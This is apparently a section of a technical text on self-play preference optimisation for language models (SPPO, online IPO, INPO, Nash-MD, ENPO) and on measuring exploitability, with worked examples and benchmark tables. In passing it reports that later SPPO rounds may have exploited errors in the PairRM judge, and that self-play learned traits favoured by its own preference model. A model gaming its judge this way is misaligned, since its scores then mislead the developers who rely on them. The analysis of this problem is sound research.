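The updates in the last two sections set the probability of every possible response exactly. With a language model, a developer can only sample a few responses per prompt, estimate how often each one wins, and adjust the network's parameters in small gradient steps. The practical methods differ mainly in how they turn comparisons into gradient steps.

### One round of SPPO

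Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with SPPO, using PairRM as the preference oracle. One round goes as follows:

1. Take about 20,000 prompts and draw K = 5 responses to each from the current model.
2. Have PairRM estimate the win probability for every pair of responses to the same prompt.
3. Average each response's win probabilities to estimate its win rate against the current model.
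4. Keep the response with the highest average PairRM score and the one with the lowest, and drop the other three.
5. Train the model for one pass through the prompts, moving the log-probability of each kept response towards a target that depends on its win rate.
6. Start the next round with the new model and a fresh set of prompts.

They stop after three rounds and keep the last model.

Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five responses and 120 for sixteen. Developers can instead compare each response with B separately drawn responses, which takes K × B comparisons.

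A small K makes the estimated win rates noisy. If each comparison is scored as either a win or a loss and a response truly wins 60% of the time, an estimate from four opponents has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes much of this noise. When Wu and colleagues estimated the win rates of the two kept responses only by comparing them with each other, the final benchmark score barely changed.

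### From the multiplicative update to a squared loss

SPPO starts from the logarithm of the basic update:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The left side is the change in log-probability that the update requires. Nobody can set this directly in a neural network, but training can search for parameters that come close. SPPO therefore minimises the average of

[log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · P(y ≻ π_t) + log Z_t]²

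over responses y drawn from the current policy π_t. The loss is zero only if the new model matches the exact update on every response the current model can produce.

The normalising constant Z_t is an average over all possible responses, so it is hard to estimate. Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with η/2. Writing w(y) for the estimated win rate, the loss becomes

[log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (w(y) − ½)]²

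A response that wins more than half its comparisons gets a positive target, and one that wins exactly half should keep its probability.

The replacement is accurate when η is small. Win rates against the current policy average one half, and the inequalities in the regret proof then put log Z_t between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. At larger step sizes, the accuracy depends on the preferences. Wu and colleagues work out two extremes for a very large number of responses. If a coin flip decides which response wins each pair, every response wins about half its comparisons and log Z_t approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, then

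log Z_t = log((exp(η) − 1)/η)

When responses are strictly ordered, the log of the exact update's normalizing constant is about 0.54η at η = 1 but 0.99η at η = 1,000, the value used in the SPPO experiments. At that value, the exact update would raise the probability of only the best 0.7% of responses, whereas the SPPO loss raises the probability of the better half.

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant need not be exact because it acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. In policy-gradient training, where each response changes the parameters in proportion to its reward, a baseline doesn't affect the average update if the responses come straight from the current policy. This no longer holds when developers keep only the best and worst responses. The best of five strictly ordered responses has an estimated win rate of 0.9, so with 0.99η as the constant,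 its target would be negative and training would make even the best response less likely. η/2 may therefore be the better choice here even when it is a poor estimate of log Z_t.

### One prompt with four responses

Suppose a model gives each of four responses to a prompt with probability 25%, and a sample of four contains each response once. The table shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column. The win rate includes each response's tie with itself.

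| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win rate | Target at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.600 | +0.100 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.550 | +0.050 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.275 |

A target of +0.125 multiplies A's probability by 1.13, and a target of −0.275 multiplies D's by 0.76. Meeting all four targets would give probabilities of 28.3%, 27.6%, 26.3% and 19.0%, which add up to 101.2%. The total exceeds 100% because the targets use η/2 in place of log Z_t, whose true value is 0.512. The exact update gives 28.0%, 27.3%, 26.0% and 18.8%, so the error is small.

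At η = 1,000 the targets are +125, +100, +50 and −275. A's log-probability starts at −1.4 and cannot exceed zero, so a rise of 125 is impossible. The exact update would move nearly all the probability to A. In the next round it would move to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. After three exact updates the model would always give B, which loses to A 70% of the time. The maximal lottery gives A half the time, C a third, B a sixth and D never.

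In practice, training stops far short of such targets. Wu and colleagues make one pass through each round's prompts with a learning rate of 0.0000005. While the log-probabilities have moved little compared with the targets, the gradient of the loss is nearly proportional to w(y) − ½, as in policy-gradient training. A large η then mostly rescales the steps, and the learning rate and length of training determine how far the policy moves.

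If developers keep only the best and worst responses, this prompt contributes A and D, and the round provides no direct signal about B or C. C should eventually get a third of the probability, but this may not happen until A is common, because C's win rate rises only then.

### Training on the difference between two responses

Subtracting the update equation for one response from that for another removes log Z_t:

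log(π_{t+1}(a) / π_t(a)) − log(π_{t+1}(b) / π_t(b)) = η · [P(a ≻ π_t) − P(b ≻ π_t)]

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to match this difference, so it needs no approximation of the constant.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that developers don't need to calculate win rates either. They adapt Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a method for fixed datasets of comparisons. Their version, online IPO, draws two responses from the current policy, asks the oracle which is better, and minimises

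[log(π(y⁺) / μ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / μ(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ the loser and μ the reference model. Every verdict has the same target, 1/(2τ), but a pair with mixed verdicts pulls in both directions. For a single pair, the best compromise is a difference of (P(a ≻ b) − ½)/τ. The model has only one probability per response, though, and it has to fit all the pairs at once. The best overall fit is a difference of

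[P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π)] / τ

In the example, A beats B 70% of the time, so that pair alone would require a difference of 0.2/τ. Their win rates against the whole mixture differ by only 0.025, so the compromise difference is 0.025/τ.

A policy that meets this condition for every pair is the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in the penalised game. Policy-gradient self-play adjusts only one of the two responses at each step, while online IPO adjusts both, which may make its gradients less noisy.

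Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues, also trains on pairs with a squared loss, but each round starts from the current policy. As *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* describes it, INPO tries to follow the basic update with a penalty. For two responses that means

log(π_{t+1}(a) / π_{t+1}(b)) = (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(a) / π_t(b)) + ητ · log(μ(a) / μ(b)) + η · [P(a ≻ π_t) − P(b ≻ π_t)]

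The product ητ determines how far each round pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

A loss that depends only on the difference between two responses can be low even when both become less likely. In the example, A should gain 0.125 and D should lose 0.275, a difference of 0.4. The loss is just as low if A loses 0.1 and D loses 0.5, and the probability then goes to responses nobody has compared. Wu and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues in which training on pairs lowered the loser's probability but barely changed the winner's. SPPO avoids this problem by giving each response its own target. The problem also disappears with enough varied pairs, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

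### The DPO loss in Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut for standard RLHF that skips the separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ(τ · [log(π(y⁺) / μ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / μ(y⁻))])

This amounts to fitting the Bradley-Terry formula, with τ times each response's log ratio as its score.

The theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses a different loss, which compares true and predicted differences in win rates, but according to Wu and colleagues, the practical version uses the DPO loss. GPT-4 scores each response numerically to form the training pairs. The developers also add responses written by GPT-4, so some opponents come from a stronger model instead of the current policy.

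The choice of loss changes the result. Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and a beats b 90% of the time. With regularisation strength τ, online IPO moves the difference between their log-probability ratios to the reference model towards 0.4/τ, while DPO moves it towards log(0.9/0.1)/τ, or about 2.2/τ. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, online DPO never converges to the regularised equilibrium unless each response wins half the time.

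DPO is closer to the game if the reference model is always the current policy. At a maximal lottery that gives every response positive probability, each response wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal and the loss leaves the policy unchanged. This doesn't show that training ever reaches the lottery. The argument also assumes that pairs are drawn at random from the policy, so it doesn't apply to training on the best and worst responses.

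### Policy gradients and other opponents

Nash-MD-PG is the version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues use for neural networks. It draws a response y from the current policy and y′ from an opponent, then moves the parameters along

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ · log(π(y) / μ(y))]

If the bracketed term is positive, the update makes y more likely. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−α) · μ(y)^α. At α = 0 this is self-play, and at α = 1 the model trains against the reference model. Values of α from 0.125 to 0.375 did best in the summarisation experiment.

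In the convergence theorem for Nash-MD, the weight on the reference model is ητ, which shrinks during training. If the weight is instead a constant α, the policy doesn't settle at the regularised equilibrium for penalty τ. Calandriello and colleagues prove that when the policy stops changing, the blend of the policy and the reference model is an equilibrium of a game with penalty τ/(1 − α). With α = ¼, that penalty is a third stronger than the one the developers set.

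Sampling from the blend is also difficult because its normalising constant sums over all possible responses. Developers instead blend the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Suppose both models begin with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes", they continue identically. After "No", the current model writes one ending 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the reference model does the reverse. With α = ½, the token-by-token blend begins with "Yes" 50% of the time, compared with 83% for the true blend, which favours responses that are likely under both models.

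IPO-MD, also from Calandriello and colleagues, draws both responses from the blend and applies the IPO loss. It has the same fixed points as Nash-MD-PG. Nash-EMA, another variant by Munos and colleagues, uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters. This roughly approximates the average policy and requires only one extra model. Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), presented at ICLR 2026, extends the game to several opponents, which can be earlier versions of the policy or different models.

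Swamy and colleagues use the win rate directly as the reward in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The main difference from SPPO is that SPPO draws all of a round's responses before training starts, while online reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues consider PPO harder to run stably on large language models, partly because algorithms like PPO maintain several components besides the policy.

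SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, add one to its loss:

SPPO loss + λ · R(π, μ)

R can be any of several measures of distance, including the usual KL divergence and forward KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, so it penalises the policy for dropping any of them. On Mistral-7B, a stronger forward KL penalty made responses shorter and less successful, while the usual KL penalty raised the unadjusted win rate and made responses longer. A mixture of the two worked best on Mistral-7B, and the usual KL penalty alone worked best on the other models.

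The penalty can also preserve variety. In a synthetic example with several equally good responses, self-play without a penalty may end up always giving one of them, while a penalty that favours spreading the probability keeps several. Both outcomes are maximal lotteries if the responses tie, so developers who want variety need something in addition to the game, such as this penalty.

| Method | Training signal | Opponent | Pull towards a fixed reference |
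|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Target for each response | Current policy | None |
| RSPO | Target for each response | Current policy | Choice of distance |
| Online IPO | Target for the difference between two responses | Current policy | KL |
| IPO-MD | Target for the difference between two responses | Blend with the reference | KL |
| INPO | Target for the difference between two responses | Current policy | KL |
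| DNO in practice | DPO loss on scored pairs | Current policy and GPT-4 | Depends on the reference in the DPO loss |
| Nash-MD-PG | Policy gradient | Blend with the reference | KL |
| Win rate in online reinforcement learning | Reward for each response | Current policy | Optional |

### Step size, number of rounds and the model to keep

*Efficient Exploration* tests INPO's step size on Llama-3-8B. With η at about 133, three rounds improved the model considerably. With η at about 1,067, the model ended up worse than it started on all four benchmark measures in every run. The KL penalty was also four times weaker in that setting, so the step size may not be the only cause. SPPO ran at η = 1,000 without such a collapse, which suggests that a step size that is safe for one loss may not be safe for another.

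More rounds don't always help. Tang and colleagues continued SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds, but performance peaked in the third and then declined. They suspect the policy had begun to exploit PairRM's errors. The theory of the average policy guarantees steady improvement only under the oracle's preferences, so a decline under a different judge doesn't contradict it.

Developers therefore need a rule for choosing a model from the run. Wu and colleagues chose their settings using PairRM's scores on held-out prompts. This takes little compute, but it can favour a model that scores well because of PairRM's errors, and they note that PairRM may favour longer responses. Calandriello and colleagues saved a model every 2,000 steps for 30,000 steps and compared each with a fixed model trained by standard RLHF. For IPO-MD they tried five penalty strengths and two values of α, which makes 150 candidates.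 With so many candidates, the top result partly reflects luck. To reduce this effect, they repeated the training three times with the winning settings and tested those models on different prompts.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

The convergence results don't cover these training runs, for several reasons:

- The steps are too large and the rounds too few. The regret bound on the average policy's exploitability includes a term of η/8, which is 125 at η = 1,000, so the bound is useless there. Tang and colleagues' theorem for RSPO requires η to be no larger than the penalty strength, and their best mixture used strengths of 0.1 and 0.5.
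- Each prompt takes part in only one round. Wu and colleagues divide about 60,000 prompts into three sets to avoid overfitting, so no prompt gets the repeated updates that the theorem describes. Progress from one round to the next depends on what the network carries over from other prompts.
- Training uses selected responses. The SPPO loss averages over responses as the policy produces them, whereas the best and worst of five are a biased sample. In the INPO runs, the developers drew eight responses per prompt and kept the 70% of pairs with the largest differences in reward, which removes most near-ties.
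- Developers keep the final policy, whereas SPPO's guarantee is for the average of all the rounds.
- One network serves all prompts, so it may be unable to make every update exactly. Raising the probability of a response to one prompt also changes the responses to others. This is how training generalises, but it can also undo progress elsewhere.

### Responses the model never samples

Training can promote a response only if the model produces it often enough for the judge to compare it. A case with two responses shows how serious this limit can be. Suppose a always beats b, but the reference model gives a with probability exp(−1/(4τ)). Against any opponent, a's win rate is ½ higher than b's, so at the regularised equilibrium the odds of a are about

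exp(−1/(4τ)) · exp(1/(2τ)) = exp(1/(4τ))

With τ = 0.01, the reference model gives *a* about once in 72 billion draws, while the equilibrium gives it practically every time. A learner that draws a billion responses from the starting policy has only a 1.4% chance of drawing *a*. Until it does, every comparison is between *b* and itself, which is always a tie, so the policy doesn't change and loses to *a* every time. Exact updates would avoid this because they use *a*'s win rate even if *a* has never been sampled.

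*Efficient Exploration* proves that INPO can fail in this way. There is a preference game in which, if n is the number of samples per round and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4τ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy stays a fixed distance from equilibrium in all T rounds. At τ = 0.01, a run with 900 million samples still has a 95% chance of failing. At τ = 0.1 the right side is below one, so the result rules out nothing. The danger lies in weak penalties, which let the equilibrium rely on responses that the starting model hardly ever gives.

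This is a worst case because it treats the options as unrelated. A language model can learn about a long text from similar ones, so that exact text doesn't need to appear in the sample. Suppose users would prefer a table to a paragraph, and the model writes a table once in 10,000 responses. Sixty thousand prompts with five responses each would produce about 30 tables, which may be enough for the model to learn the general preference. If the model wrote a table once in ten million responses, the chance of seeing even one would be about 3%.

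Sampling settings can make rare responses even rarer. The *Efficient Exploration* experiments generated training responses at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens that together make up roughly the last 10% of the probability. With that top-p, some responses can't appear in training even though the policy gives them positive probability. Wu and colleagues used neither restriction.

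Good exploration is harder in a game than in reward maximisation. A learner maximising a score needs to find responses with high scores. A learner looking for an equilibrium also needs to find the opponents that beat its current policy, and these change as the policy changes. The paper's remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, whose only purpose is to produce informative responses. Each round has three steps:

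1. Draw pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, add them to the pairs from earlier rounds, and estimate each response's win rate against the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the penalised update on these pairs, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping the current policy's own responses likely. This stops the policy from moving too far on limited evidence.
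3. Choose a new explorer. Its responses should be those on which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, given how closely the existing pairs restrict that difference.

With this change, the bound on the total distance from equilibrium over T rounds grows roughly with √T and no longer grows exponentially as τ shrinks. It still depends on a coefficient that measures how hard the set of policies is to explore. The method also compares all the accumulated responses with fresh samples from each new policy, so by round 100 a single round takes about a million comparisons. Choosing the explorer requires a search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for a language model.

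A simplified version, DENPO, replaces that search with an approximation that takes less compute and keeps the extra term. It draws two responses per prompt and compares them with four more from the current policy. At the step size where INPO collapsed, DENPO still improved on the starting model. The two methods differ in both exploration and the stabilising term, so this result doesn't show how much exploration contributed. A scalar reward model supplied the training verdicts, so the experiment didn't test exploration with cyclic preferences either.

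### Use in released models

Several models trained this way are publicly available. Snorkel AI published a version of Mistral-7B after three rounds of DPO, in which PairRM picked the best and worst of the model's own responses. Wu and colleagues released the code for SPPO, and Tang and colleagues ran their own tests on the published third-round model. These are research models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Calandriello and colleagues used a policy with 770 million parameters and left conversational models with over 100 billion to future work.

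Research releases contain little information about how companies train their commercial assistants. A company that reports using comparisons, or several rounds of preference training, may not be using self-play, because standard RLHF can include both. To tell, we would need to know whether the training signal is a win rate or a fitted score, and whether the opponents come from the current policy. A system that scores each response separately and maximises the score isn't playing the preference game, even if it generates new responses in every round.

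## Testing whether a trained model is near a maximal lottery

Exploitability directly shows whether a model trained by self-play is close to a maximal lottery, which the scores from the training run do not. It is the best win rate any opponent can reach against the model, minus one half, and it is zero only at a maximal lottery. The difficulty of measuring it depends mainly on whether developers can list the possible responses.

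### When the responses fit in a table

For a short list of options, multiplying the matrix of win probabilities by the policy's probabilities gives every option's win rate against the policy. The exploitability is the highest of these win rates minus one half. Opponents that mix several options need no separate check.

Among the four responses A to D from the previous section, A has the highest win rate, 62.5%, against a policy that gives each of them a quarter of the time, so that policy's exploitability is 0.125. One exact update with η = 1 reduces it to 0.104. A policy that always gives B has an exploitability of 0.2, because A beats B 70% of the time.

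Papers report exploitability on different scales. Wang and colleagues use the duality gap, which adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. When both players use the same policy, their gains are equal, so the gap is twice the exploitability. Swamy and colleagues score preferences from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which also doubles the values.

Comparing a policy's probabilities with those of a maximal lottery can be misleading, because policies that favour different but equally good paraphrases have the same exploitability.

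### Looking for an opponent

For open-ended text, nobody can compute every response's win rate, but developers can start with the model's own responses. At a maximal lottery, every response the model can give wins exactly half its comparisons with responses sampled from the model. If some of the model's responses regularly beat the others, the model is not at a maximal lottery. This is hard to detect in small samples. Even if every verdict were a coin flip, the share of comparisons a response wins against seven others would have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

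The same idea gives an opponent that needs no training. It draws n responses from the model, has the oracle compare them, and returns the best one. If the oracle ranks all the model's responses in a strict order, this opponent beats a single fresh response n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for n = 8. A model can pass this test and still be easy to beat, because the opponent can only use responses the model itself produces. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model that always plays rock would tie with this opponent but lose every round to paper.

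Developers therefore also need responses that the model would not write itself. They can collect 50 candidates for a prompt from several other models and compare each with 50 responses from the model under test. The best candidate's win rate will look too high, because even if all 50 candidates were evenly matched with the model, the luckiest would win about 66% of its comparisons. Developers therefore have to use new comparisons to estimate the best candidate's win rate.

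A stronger method is to train an opponent:

1. Freeze the model under test.
2. Start the opponent from a copy of that model, or from a different model.
3. For each training prompt, draw one response from each and ask the oracle which is better.
4. Reward the opponent for winning, and repeat until its win rate stops rising.
5. Measure the win rate on new prompts.

Training an opponent against the frozen model is easier than self-play because each response has a fixed win rate against that model. The opponent is therefore maximising an ordinary reward and cannot cycle between strategies.

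Training an opponent against the frozen model gives only a lower bound on the model's exploitability. If the opponent wins 58% of the time, the exploitability is at least 0.08, apart from sampling error. A win rate of 50% may only mean that the opponent missed a better strategy. An opponent that starts from the frozen model may never try a winning style that this model almost never produces. Starting several opponents from different models reduces this risk.

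Developers can check how well the search finds winning opponents by running it on a model with a known weakness. For instance, they could train a copy of the model to always write in a style that loses to another style 70% of the time. If the search doesn't find an opponent that exploits that weakness, its failure to find one that beats the real model is only weak evidence that the real model is near a maximal lottery.

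The opponent must choose its response without seeing the one it will face. An opponent that sees the other response first can beat even a perfect lottery, just as a player who has seen rock can always play paper. Pásztor and colleagues' Follower sees the Leader's answers, so its 60.5% win rate against them does not measure the Leader's exploitability.

But an opponent may use a different strategy for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, and two rival models each win 40% of comparisons against the trained model. One wins 60% on coding prompts and 20% on the rest, and the other does the reverse. An opponent that copies the first on coding prompts and the second on the rest wins 60% of the time. A model can therefore beat every rival on average and still be exploitable.

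A test of whether training reached its target should use the same preference oracle as training, because exploitability is defined by that oracle's preferences. Different judges, ideally people, can show whether the target was a good one.

### How many comparisons a test needs

If each comparison gives a win or a loss, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.5/√n after n independent comparisons. A win rate of 52% is therefore two standard errors above 50% after 2,500 comparisons. For 55% it takes 400 comparisons, and for 51% it takes 10,000.

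With 2,500 comparisons, a true win rate of 52% will be detected only about half the time, because the threshold of two standard errors above 50% is also 52%. About 5,000 comparisons raise that chance to 80%.

Spreading the comparisons over many prompts gives a more precise estimate of an opponent's win rate. If the win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, 25 comparisons on each of 100 prompts give a standard error of about 1.8 points. The same 2,500 comparisons, each on a different prompt, would give about one point. The error is larger with 100 prompts because the choice of prompts adds more uncertainty.

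Noisy verdicts make an advantage harder to detect. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, every margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and so is the measured exploitability, but the maximal lotteries stay the same. With ε = 0.2, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 6,900 comparisons. A judge that returns probabilities instead of single verdicts can reduce this number. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, 900 comparisons give a standard error of one percentage point.

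### Games with a known solution

Researchers who design the preferences themselves can know the correct equilibrium before training begins. Swamy and colleagues did this in the three-option test from the first section, varying the sizes of the groups of raters and calculating the equilibrium for each combination. Self-play closely matched the equilibrium in every case.

When the groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and none of them is a majority, each option's equilibrium probability is one minus twice the share of the group that ranks it second. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, this gives A 60%, B 10% and C 30%, as in the earlier example. Unequal groups make a better test than equal ones because a policy stuck at one-third for each option fails only when the groups are unequal. With the groups above, an opponent that always gives B would beat such a policy 55% of the time.

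Swamy and colleagues let the reward-based method collect new comparisons and update its reward model throughout the run, so outdated training data didn't cause its usual collapse to one option. These updates made it a strong version of a reward-based method. In other tests, performance fell when they froze the reward model partway through.

Their circling four-legged robot is a less exact test. The preferences divide the ground into slices of 45 degrees, and within a slice, finishing further from the centre is better. They could not calculate the equilibrium, but by symmetry it must cover all directions equally and keep away from the centre. The distribution of the robot's finishing positions, averaged over training, did both and formed a circle with a radius of about 10.

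The average does not show how easy the robot would be to beat at any one time. If a saved policy always finishes in one slice, an opponent that finishes in the next slice wins every comparison, so the policy's exploitability is one half. The practical version of the algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data. This is sensible when one behaviour is best, but when preferences form a cycle it may select a policy that another saved policy always beats.

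The equilibrium is also known when preferences are based on a true reward, because it is the policy with the highest reward. In simulated control tasks where the run with more reward always won the comparison, self-play matched or outperformed the reward-based method. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some verdicts at random, self-play still matched the reward-based method in some tasks but did noticeably worse in others. The noise doesn't change the equilibrium, so self-play must have had trouble reaching it. A learned reward model averages over many noisy verdicts, whereas the self-play method used each one directly.

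In another task, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the run below a limit. A policy that earns at a steady pace can collect at most four times that limit. Self-play consistently exceeded this total, which is possible only by earning quickly at first and then slowing down. The reward-based method often failed to do so.

Wang and colleagues measured the duality gap of final policies in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker with a known solution. Standard deep reinforcement-learning methods converged poorly, even in this small game. Poker has hidden cards and no preference oracle, so the result is more about the learning algorithms than about language models.

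### Three colours on a language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, before it had been trained to follow instructions. They used a single prompt to ask it for a favourite colour from a short list.

The data consisted of 2,048 records, each made by picking two colours at random, picking a simulated voter, and recording which colour the voter preferred. The self-play oracle returned the percentage of votes for each colour in these records. Any listed colour beat any text that was not a listed colour. For comparison, standard RLHF was run with a reward model trained on the same records.

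| Preferences | Maximal lottery | Self-play | Standard RLHF | Exploitability after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Always blue | Nearly always blue | Nearly always red | About 0.1 |
| The same voters without green | Always blue | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue | Near 0 |
| Three-way cycle | One third each | About one third each | Always green | About 0.17 |

The last column follows from the voters' preferences. Blue beats red 60% of the time in the first test, and in the cycle some other colour beats green two thirds of the time.

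The first two tests confirm voting theory's prediction that adding green makes RLHF switch from blue to red. In the cycle, RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary, because policy training magnified small differences between scores that should have been equal.

There were enough records to support these conclusions. Each pair of colours appeared about 683 times, so a recorded majority of 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points and is very unlikely to favour the wrong colour. In the cycle, chance differences in the records would shift the exact lottery by about three points per colour, so the reported shares of about a third are as close as the data allow.

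The test leaves out most of what makes language difficult. The options are three single words that the model can easily produce, the oracle uses the exact win probabilities in its data, and the model never has to generalize from one prompt to another.

### Why the colours did not circle

The basic update moves away from the equilibrium of a cycle, so an even split among the colours needs an explanation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues changed several things that could have kept the policy near equal shares:

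- They increased the entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading the probability over several responses, but give no value for it.
- They drew 10% of every training batch uniformly from the three colours.
- Their algorithm returns the equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The paper sets the KL penalty towards the starting model to zero, so the penalty cannot be the reason. It doesn't specify whether its plots show the final policy or the mixture, and it doesn't test removing the changes one at a time.

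If the plots show the mixture, the result matches what theory predicts for the average policy. If they show the final policy, the entropy bonus is the most likely explanation. With three options, an entropy bonus of strength τ has the same effect as a KL penalty of strength τ towards equal shares, and this kind of penalty makes a circling policy spiral inward.

With exact updates, even a weak bonus (τ = 0.02) can be enough to make the policy converge in the cycle. When each win has a probability of two thirds, a policy that starts near equal shares moves towards them for any step size up to about 4. The same bonus would barely be visible in the first test, where the equilibrium still gives blue 98.7% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because the experiment used PPO instead of exact updates.

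The uniform samples probably matter less for stability. They prevent any colour from disappearing by keeping every colour in the comparisons. But in an even cycle, a uniformly random opponent ties with every colour, so making a tenth of the opponents uniform reduces all the win-rate differences by a tenth without changing their direction. A third possibility is that the model started near equal shares and stayed there because it took only small steps.

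The cycle was a poor choice for telling these explanations apart, because its maximal lottery is the uniform distribution, which the entropy bonus also favours. A policy that ignored the preferences between colours and spread its probability evenly would have passed the test. Groups of 45%, 35% and 20% would have separated the two explanations, because the maximal lottery would not have been uniform.

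The comparison with RLHF in the cycle has the same weakness. RLHF had no entropy bonus, and with one it would also have given similar shares to three colours with nearly equal scores. This objection doesn't apply to the first test, where RLHF favoured red and self-play favoured blue, because a pull towards equal shares cannot change which colour is favoured.

### Fourteen summarisers in a tournament

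The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, first released in 2023, comes closer to practical use. They compared every pair of 14 models, using 2,000 judgements from PaLM 2 per pair. The results form a preference matrix whose options are whole policies.

Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model beat all 13 other models, so it is the Condorcet winner of the set. Its narrowest win was 53.0%, against Nash-MD with a weight of 0.375. The 95% margin of error is at most 2.3 points, so the confidence interval for that win narrowly excludes 50%.

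For every other model, the win rate of its strongest opponent in the tournament gives a lower bound on its exploitability under PaLM 2's preferences. The table shows five of the 14.

| Model | Win rate against the starting model | Strongest opponent in the set | That opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 98.7% | Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 53.0% |
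| Plain self-play | 98.3% | Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 59.2% |
| Standard RLHF | 99.0% | Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Trained against the starting model | 94.3% | Standard RLHF | 85.2% |

Plain self-play therefore has an exploitability of at least about 0.09, and standard RLHF has one of at least about 0.10. The model trained against the starting model is far easier to beat, with an exploitability of at least 0.35.

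The tournament gives no such bound for its winner, but that is only weak evidence that the winner is hard to beat, because nobody trained an opponent against it. Munos and colleagues had already trained one model against a fixed opponent and could have trained another against the winner. Even the existing models might be enough to beat it. The table averages over all the texts, so an opponent that picked the best of the 13 models for each text could win more than half the time, even though each model loses overall.

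The matrix also contains a cycle. Standard RLHF beat plain self-play 51.1% of the time, plain self-play beat a model made by averaging past parameters 51.2% of the time, and that model beat standard RLHF 51.0% of the time. All three results are well within the margin of error, so the cycle may be due to chance. It doesn't affect the Condorcet winner, which beat all three of these models.

The result depends heavily on the judge. A second table from the same experiment uses the preference model from the game-based training as the judge, includes the KL penalty, and is based on 1,000 comparisons per pair. By this measure, plain self-play beat standard RLHF 74.1% of the time, compared with only 48.9% when PaLM 2 was the judge. Some of the difference may come from the penalty, which lowers the scores of models that have moved further from the starting model. The rest suggests that self-play learned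 traits that score well under the preference model it was trained with but not under PaLM 2, whereas the RLHF model was trained with a separate reward model.

Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 came first in this table too. Its closest wins were 52.9% and 53.1%, within the 3.2-point margin of error.

### What benchmark scores can show

Most evidence for self-play methods consists of win rates against a fixed set of answers. The table collects some results from earlier sections. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 scores for SPPO are adjusted for length.

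| Method and base model | Oracle | Judge | Baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | PairRM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | PairRM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o's ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's answers | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Same as the oracle | Starting model | 50% | 70–72% |

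The SPPO results date from 2024, and their base models and baseline are several generations old. The results are still evidence that the method can improve a model, but they provide little evidence of how it would compare with current methods.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why such scores do not measure exploitability. Suppose the benchmark opponent always plays scissors. A player who always plays rock wins every round, but has an exploitability of one half, the worst possible value. The benchmark ranks this player above one who picks each move a third of the time, even though the second player, who wins only half the points, has an exploitability of zero.

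Testing against more opponents helps only if developers look at the worst result. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock and a player who picks at random both average 50% against a panel with one player for each move. But the rock player loses every round to paper, while the random player averages 50% against each member of the panel. Training against several opponents, as MNPO does, is also limited, because the policy may remain weak against a strategy that none of them uses.

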